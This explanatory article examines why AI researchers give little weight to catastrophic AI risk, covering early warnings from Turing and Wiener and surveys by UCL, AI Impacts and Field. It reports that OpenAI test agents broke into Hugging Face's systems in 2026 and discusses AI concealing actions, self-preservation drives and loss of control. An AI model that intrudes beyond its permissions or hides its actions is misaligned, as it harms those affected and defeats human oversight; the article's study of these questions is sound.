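# Why technical communities discount distant AI risks, and what has been done about it

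## What does it mean to discount a distant AI risk?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI systems will cause harm on the scale of mass death, or that people will permanently lose control of such systems. Mathematicians and computer scientists have warned of it since the early 1950s. Most people who build AI nevertheless work on something else, though many say in surveys that the risk deserves attention. Observers often say that these people "discount" the risk, meaning that they give it less weight than its possible size might suggest. This is not necessarily a criticism, since someone who gives little weight to a very unlikely event may be reasoning well.

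### Terms

Near-term harm is damage that AI systems already do or could do soon, such as fraud, biased decisions, misinformation or job loss. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity could recover.

Debates about AI often confuse how large a harm is with when it will happen. "Distant" describes when somebody expects a harm to occur. A catastrophe can also be near, as it is for a person who expects one in three years.

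The term safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a review of the Chernobyl accident, but left its meaning open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant take priority over everything else and get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group meant habits of thought as well as rules, and it expected a plant's operator to put safety ahead of production and project schedules where necessary. Because it foresaw that everyone in the industry would reply "But this is what we do already", it also listed visible signs an organisation could use to examine itself.

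The agency later widened its wording from nuclear plants to "protection and safety" in general, as ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) records. Other industries have not agreed on a single definition. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, includes one from the Confederation of British Industry: "The way we do things around here". For AI, a workable definition is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals.

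The IAEA's phrase "warranted by their significance" is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Reactor engineers agree that a meltdown would be significant, but AI developers disagree about whether loss of control is a serious possibility. Staff who never think about loss of control could therefore sincerely believe that their laboratory meets the IAEA's standard.

### Three things people call discounting

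A simple formula separates the first two. Suppose a person weighs a future harm as

W = p × H ÷ (1 + r)^t

where p is the probability of the harm, H its size, t the number of years until it happens and r the rate at which the person marks down later outcomes. Take a harm thirty years away. At r = 5 per cent a year, the time factor alone cuts its weight to about 23 per cent. An engineer who puts the probability at 10 per cent and marks down the future at that rate will give the harm the same weight as a colleague who puts the probability at 2.3 per cent and does not mark down the future at all. Their budgets for preventing it would match, although they disagree about both the facts and the value of later lives.

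Economists call the first engineer's habit temporal discounting, which means valuing an outcome less because it comes later. Her colleague judges the harm improbable. The formula does not capture the remaining attitude, in which a person gives the harm a large W, says so when asked, and does nothing about it.

These attitudes are hard to tell apart, as an invented example shows. An engineer works for a company that sells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with tools and little human supervision. This one pays suppliers' invoices. On Monday she fixes a bug that paid one supplier twice. On Tuesday she skips a lunchtime talk on whether AI systems could escape human control. On Wednesday, after the usual tests, she gives the agent permission to change suppliers' bank details. On Thursday a colleague asks her to help with a new test of whether the agent ever exceeds its instructions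 and hides it, and she says she has no time. When the product ships on Friday, she has logged forty hours on it that week and none on catastrophic risk.

If she discounts by time, she probably does so in other matters too. For example, she may keep putting off the replacement of a software library that its maker will abandon in three years, and say that people in 2056 can deal with their own problems. A higher estimate of the probability would change her mind only a little, because she gives less weight to anything thirty years away. She might be persuaded more by an argument about what people owe to those who live later, or by good evidence that the date is much closer than she assumed.

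An engineer who thinks the harm is improbable still replaces the library promptly and pays into her pension, but she skips the talk because she expects science fiction. Lectures on duties to future people wouldn't change her mind, since she already accepts those duties and doubts the forecast. She needs evidence, such as a well-run experiment that tests whether agents like hers conceal their actions. The results might confirm her view, and then her behavior would need no correction.

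An engineer who is worried about AI risk may sign an open letter about it and still spend her week on the same work as everyone else. Persuading her further would not help, because she already agrees. She lacks time, or a manager who counts a new safety test as real work, or a job that makes her responsible for such tests. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture, advised investigators to look for mismatches between what an organisation professes and what its people do, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* applies his advice to reactors. Such a mismatch does not prove hypocrisy, because some division of labour is sensible, and a dentist can think climate change is grave and remain a dentist. It is harder to excuse when the person's own daily work bears on the danger.

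Actual people combine these attitudes, and a survey answer or a timesheet alone will rarely show the mixture.

### Who belongs to the technical community

Technical communities include several groups with different powers. Academic AI researchers choose their own problems, within the limits of grants and careers, but seldom decide what reaches the public. Product engineers mostly connect models trained by other companies to customers, databases and payment systems. Staff of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, work closest to the systems at issue and have some say over training, testing and release. A remedy such as a reading list may suit a doctoral student but do nothing for an engineer with a tight deadline.

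The boundaries between these communities are loose because people move between them. Andrew Ng, for example, taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and by 2015 led research at the Chinese search company Baidu.

### Warnings and their reception, 1951 to 2023

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing reasoned that if a machine can think, it might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede humanity. People don't worry about that, because they have lived alongside these animals for a long time without seeing them grow much cleverer, and so expect no such event for millions of years. Turing agreed, but he thought the danger from machines was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he expected it within the next thousand years if it came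 at all.

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, and "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He did not expect this view to be well received. He told his radio audience that most scientists were contemptuous of the popular idea that computers were brains, and that many people opposed the notion of a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea".

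In 1952 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, still thought that computers endangered people only as an embodiment of human "stupidities and shortcomings". By the end of the decade he saw a danger in the machines' speed and capacity to learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

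Wiener's argument began with checkers programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. Such a program may use tactics its author did not foresee. It also works faster than its author can follow, so a human may understand a mistake only after the machine has made it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. He concluded that people who cannot intervene partway through had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

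Wiener also explained why scientists might overlook long-run consequences. Fifty years in the development of science, he wrote, are like a day in a person's life, so any one scientist can see only a small part of the process he contributes to. Checking whether the whole process still serves human ends takes an effort of imagination that he called "difficult, exacting, and only limitedly achievable". He was harsher in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview about whether computers might get the upper hand, where he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

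Four months after Wiener's article, Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, argued the opposite in the same journal, *Science*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them by rules the programmer had set. Samuel thought that Wiener had misunderstood what a program is, and his objection did not depend on how distant the risk was.

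Samuel had not softened his view two decades later. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) called the later warnings "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears "largely unjustified", though he admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's early expectations in handling information. He had a fair case on the record up to 1981, since computers had become very useful and none had seized control of anything. But his reply did little to address the bottle-factory example, in which the machine has no will and does exactly what its owner asked.

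I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing's, supplied the idea that later warnings relied on most. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he added, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often cite him for the warning alone, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine.

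AI's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), formally examined these ideas in 2008 and 2009. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five names, including Ng's. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, but its chairs limited the parallel. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing.

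*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One group of panellists proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges" such as privacy. The panel still favoured more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a sharper definition of the intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, summarised the discussion without reporting a vote or probability, so their account doesn't show how many members dissented.

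In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, the panel's co-chair, Bart Selman, recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that its members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. Five years later, he found that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

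In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People usually repeat this as a joke about improbability, and Ng did say that he saw no "realistic path" from current software to evil machines. He also said that the problem was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away. He gave a third reason, separate from probability and timing: "it's just not productive to work on that right now". A person can accept that a danger is real, care fully about its victims and still believe that nobody yet knows enough to do useful work on it.

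That last claim was the most open to dispute at the time. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that keeping highly intelligent systems safe would be so difficult that research should start even if such systems were decades off. Ng's shorter version of the comparison omits the claim. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng told a conference in 2015, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng expected the harm to be unemployment. In 2019 he told Stanford News, in *Stanford's Robot Makers*, that general intelligence might still be hundreds or thousands of years away.

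Other builders of AI had taken the danger more seriously for some time. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. After that, no one could describe the warnings as coming from outside AI. But the statement contained no probability, date or promise, so a signature is weak evidence of anything beyond stated concern.

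### "Near" and "distant" as moving labels

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman discussed malicious software that might use AI to learn about its targets and secretly act against them. "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred", they wrote, but they recommended research before any evidence appeared. AI agents now write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI described in its August 2026 incident report. A security engineer today would classify such intrusions as near-term harm.

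Some forecasts have been too early and others too late. Wiener expected the automatic factory much sooner than it arrived, and Samuel blamed the delay on the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world, especially giving them sight. Meanwhile, automatic translation and speech transcription, which Wiener had thought were still far off, became ordinary products. A researcher who called a risk "distant" in 2015 and one who uses the word in 2026 may therefore mean quite different events, and their answers can be compared only if each specifies the event and the year by which they expect it.

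## How much do AI researchers worry about catastrophe?

Two figures dominate the debate over how AI researchers view catastrophic risk, and they appear to conflict. In a survey by University College London (UCL), 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. In a survey by AI Impacts, a California-based research project on the future of AI, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent. Researchers answered the UCL survey in the summer of 2024 and the AI Impacts survey that December, so timing does not explain the difference. Both surveys took place at least a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

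### The greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the UCL team's survey. The team extracted the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. It then emailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were unpaid. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations.

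The paper gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 per cent of those invited (5,318 people) finished it, and the team used the answers of 4.3 per cent (4,260). Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, puts UCL's rate at 4 per cent in the project's *FAQ*, which defends its own methods.

The 3 per cent comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent, or roughly 126 people, mentioned existential risk, and 4.0 per cent wrote about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human direction.

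The boundaries between these categories are debatable. One respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work) "is approaching but we are not ready", and the team filed this under "safety", which had 1.6 per cent. "Advanced AI" had 2.0 per cent and "disempowerment" 1.0. All five categories together cover at most 12 per cent, since some answers may appear in more than one. That is several times the headline figure, though still a small minority.

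Malicious use is harder to interpret. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. Someone who wrote "bad actors" may have been thinking of phishing emails or an engineered virus. The 3 per cent therefore counts people whose main fear is extinction or a similar outcome, and some people who fear other catastrophes are probably counted in other categories. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. She found that the share was about 3 per cent in both universities and industry.

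Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with where they worked. Just over half of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, only 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed named hype more often (10 per cent, against 2 per cent of those who agreed).

The UCL survey also found that 87 per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, the shares were 57 and 28 per cent. Somebody who thinks the benefits and risks are both enormous could naturally answer that they balance, so the 87 per cent does not show that researchers consider the risks small. Many do seem to consider both large. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025),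 cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 41 per cent, saw high risks and high benefits.

### The probability of the worst outcome

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It invited authors from two conferences until 2022, and from five conferences and a journal since then. In its oldest question on the subject, respondents imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then estimate how likely the long-run results are to be good or bad. The worst option is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

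Later waves added a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version is limited to cases in which humans fail to control AI, and another to the next hundred years. Each respondent sees the older question and one randomly chosen version of the new one.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Median answers |
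|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad outcome: 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad outcome: 5%. Extinction or disempowerment: 5%. The same through failure to control AI: 10% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2022, plus extinction or disempowerment within 100 years: 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment: 10% |

AI Impacts published the fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports that the average answer to the general question was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva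 existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median and a rounded average of 18 per cent.

Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled, from 5 to 10 per cent. Opinion probably moved towards concern, but by less than the doubling suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share of people answering 10 or more rises from slightly below half to slightly above it. DailyAI reported that this share was already between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent in 2023, depending on the question.

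The table also shows a higher median for the question about failure to control AI than for the general question in both 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 result. The general probability can't be the smaller one, because every extinction that follows from a failure to control AI is also an extinction caused by AI. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't all be right. Describing how the disaster would happen seems to make people rate it as more likely.

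Wording affected the forecasts of AI progress even more. In December 2024, respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. The reason for the 56-year gap isn't clear, but a group whose answers to two similar questions differ this much is unlikely to have a precise view about extinction.

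### Why both headlines can be true

Suppose that 100 researchers each think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but 97 of them worry more about something else, such as fraud or unemployment. A survey of their probability estimates will report 10 per cent and a survey of their greatest worries will report 3 per cent, although their opinions are the same in both. AI Impacts asked only for p in the previous section's formula, the probability of the harm. UCL's respondents had to compare the harm's whole weight, including its size and how soon they expected it, with that of every other harm they could think of. A researcher may also worry most about harms she already sees or can do something about.

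AI Impacts' data show this pattern too. In the December 2024 wave, 83 per cent of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, about 70 per cent for dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In both surveys, then, misinformation worries more researchers than rogue AI does, though many people cite the surveys as if they conflicted.

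Nearly half of respondents (46 per cent) were seriously concerned about badly aimed AI when they did not have to choose between worries. A single-choice question misses people who are seriously concerned about one risk but more concerned about another. Karanam's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and adds, "Our survey suggests not". Her survey supports a weaker conclusion, that few researchers are *most* concerned about it.

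Headlines about a "10 per cent chance" need similar care. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (September 2026) discussed an estimate from one person, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The AI Impacts median, by contrast, has no deadline and also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may put only a small part of their probability on extinction.

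### Support for more safety research

Researchers' support for safety work has risen, and most of the increase came by 2021. In 2016, 47 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers by a different team, found 68 per cent. The AI Impacts surveys of 2023 and 2024 found 70 and 72 per cent.

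These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because the 2021 paper defined AI safety broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". An engineer who wants fewer errors from an image classifier could support that without ever thinking about extinction. Respondents were also comparing the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount at the time. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2024, somebody who wanted "more" in both years wanted a larger amount in the second. A steady 70 per cent could therefore mean that demand is still growing.

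The question also involved no trade-off, since respondents did not have to say whether the money or staff should come from their own field. AI Impacts came closer to posing a real choice when it asked the December 2024 sample which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic. Their answers split almost evenly, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

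### Newer surveys, before and after July 2026

"Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence: A Delphi Study of 272 International Experts", by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave higher estimates over a shorter period. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. This one ran for three rounds in late 2025 and was published in June 2026, so the experts did not know about the Hugging Face attack. They judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They then estimated the same risks assuming that people had taken cost-effective precautions. Every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10 per cent, including those for weapons and cyberattacks, inequality and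 unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

The definition of catastrophe explains much of this. It covered more than a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses above 100 billion US dollars, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, so its answers do not represent AI researchers as a group. When the experts were asked for their top three concerns, their answers varied almost as much as those of the UCL respondents, and the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent.

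The probability rises again when the event is less severe. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, a month before the attack, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance. An earlier forecasting tournament by the same institute put human extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent, as IDM notes. The two forecasts came from different panels, but the difference between the events was much larger than the difference between the panels.

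Only one of these surveys took place after the summer's incidents. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including a preprint, could take part. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This figure probably comes from the same poll, with two answers combined.

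Of the respondents, 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, and 9.7 per cent, or about ten people, expected an extremely bad one. Most respondents thought the major dangers lay in how people would use AI and in its effects on society.

The Cybernews poll supports few conclusions because it had only 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points either way on a result near 50 per cent, and these respondents volunteered online. A person can also call something "plausible" while thinking it has a 2 per cent chance of happening. There is no earlier poll of the same kind to show whether the summer's events changed these researchers' minds, and the latest answers in the larger surveys date from 2024.

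### Who answered, and who asked

When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on a forum, one of the first replies objected that only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 had taken part, and that those who saw little danger in AI might not have opened the survey at all. In December 2024 the response rate fell to about 10 per cent of 19,874 invitations, so the views of the other 90 per cent can only be inferred. An estimated 760 respondents to that survey, or just under 4 per cent of everyone invited, gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent.

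AI Impacts has a good reply to the worst version of this suspicion, that worried activists produced the result. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received 50 dollars, which gave indifferent people a reason to take part. About 95 per cent of those who started reached the final page, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample.

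Smaller biases remain, and they don't all shift the results in the same direction. Women took part less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. Staff of frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. These biases wouldn't turn a median of 5 per cent into zero, but they could account for the difference between 5 and 10.

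UCL's sample has similar problems and fewer safeguards. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to be typical. They sent two reminders, so AI Impacts is slightly too harsh in saying that they do not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure this bias. However, their paper does not compare respondents with non-respondents. The published paper does explain step by step how the population was selected, although AI Impacts says the choice was not transparent.

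The dispute over framing is about what a survey of experts is for. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as having "a focus on existential risk", treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and doesn't let them frame the risks in their own way. AI Impacts answers that its numbers are rough guesses, but they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

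UCL's paper also takes a position, calling existential risks "speculative" and urging policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public. Because its survey question used the phrase "one thing", the figure for any single worry was bound to be small. Each organisation has thus published a headline that suits its own outlook. This is less troubling because their detailed results agree on the ranking of worries.

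### Do the numbers express beliefs?

A researcher who writes "5 per cent" may not mean anything so definite. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), who gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than estimates given as percentages. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result, and that a person who really meant one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is reasonable, but it remains unclear which way of asking better reflects what people believe.

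People who could hardly remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. This defends AI Impacts against the charge of activism, but it also suggests that many of the answers may be first impressions, made up on the spot to fill in a form. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, so reflection does not seem to make the worry disappear. However, people who find a danger credible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts looked further into the reasons for such estimates.

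In the December 2024 answers, about 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 63 per cent were most optimistic about AI developing at its current pace or faster. If both shares hold for the whole sample, at least roughly 14 per cent of respondents held both views. They may not take their 10 per cent estimate seriously, or they may accept the risk because they expect large benefits, such as cures for diseases that would otherwise kill their children. In 2016 the median researcher thought an extremely good outcome was four times as likely as an extremely bad one.

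## What reasons do unworried researchers give?

Some researchers give AI catastrophe little weight because they have examined the argument and rejected it, while others have never examined it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) used a survey to investigate which beliefs lie behind people's estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA:AI, a Cambridge programme whose fellows include AI safety researchers, and published it before the agent incidents of 2026.

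### A survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from his own fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that fellowship. He turned common objections from Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers into nine statements and asked respondents to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

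The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with eight of the statements, then the average rating in each occupational group. Fifty-seven per cent agreed with the ninth statement, that some AI systems may have a welfare of their own that people should care about.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
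| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
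| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed from everyone else on most of these statements, while academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Industry staff were the most likely to think people overstate the risks, but the least likely to think safety work is a waste of time.

But the groups were very small. Field reports that 66.3 per cent of respondents were academics, 16.3 per cent worked in industry and 9.3 per cent in AI safety. These percentages fit a total of 86 respondents rather than 111, which would mean about eight safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. If one of the eight safety researchers had answered 5 instead of 1, their average would have risen by half a point.

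Of the respondents, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought those risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, though people usually assign them to opposing sides. Someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

Field found two clusters of opinions that tended to go together. The first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", combines the beliefs that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents with these views tended to want AGI sooner. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned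 about catastrophe. Field linked two opinions when their correlation reached 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so many respondents must hold opinions from both clusters.

Field also asked how well respondents knew several terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Field writes in his abstract that 21 per cent of experts "had heard of" the idea. In his detailed results, however, 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent or so knew a little about it.

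### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Respondents who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. For example, Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

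That may be true, but a correlation can't establish it. People who already find the danger credible have a reason to read about it, so concern may lead to familiarity. Occupation could also produce the pattern, since safety researchers learn these terms at work and presumably chose that work partly because they were worried. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

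People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, but 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives.

A sceptic could use Field's figures equally well to argue the opposite, that concern comes from ignorance of how the systems work. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning concepts.

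A small experiment within the survey came closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. When respondents rated the statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

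Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading for five minutes is also very different from learning a subject. A proper test would teach these concepts to a random half of a large group of researchers and compare the two halves months later.

Some respondents explained their doubts in their own words. One objected that the text naively extended a trend that might level off. When asked separately for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent answered that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Both objections deserve an answer on their merits.

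### Doubtful assumptions

Many sceptics think that extinction by AI would require too many unlikely things to happen in turn. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the usual scenario as a chain of three claims and questions each one: there will be an intelligence explosion, it will produce superintelligence, and the result will be lethally misaligned with human interests. The combined probability can be low even when each claim seems fairly plausible. If each of three steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all three happening is 12.5 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, the total falls below 1 per cent.

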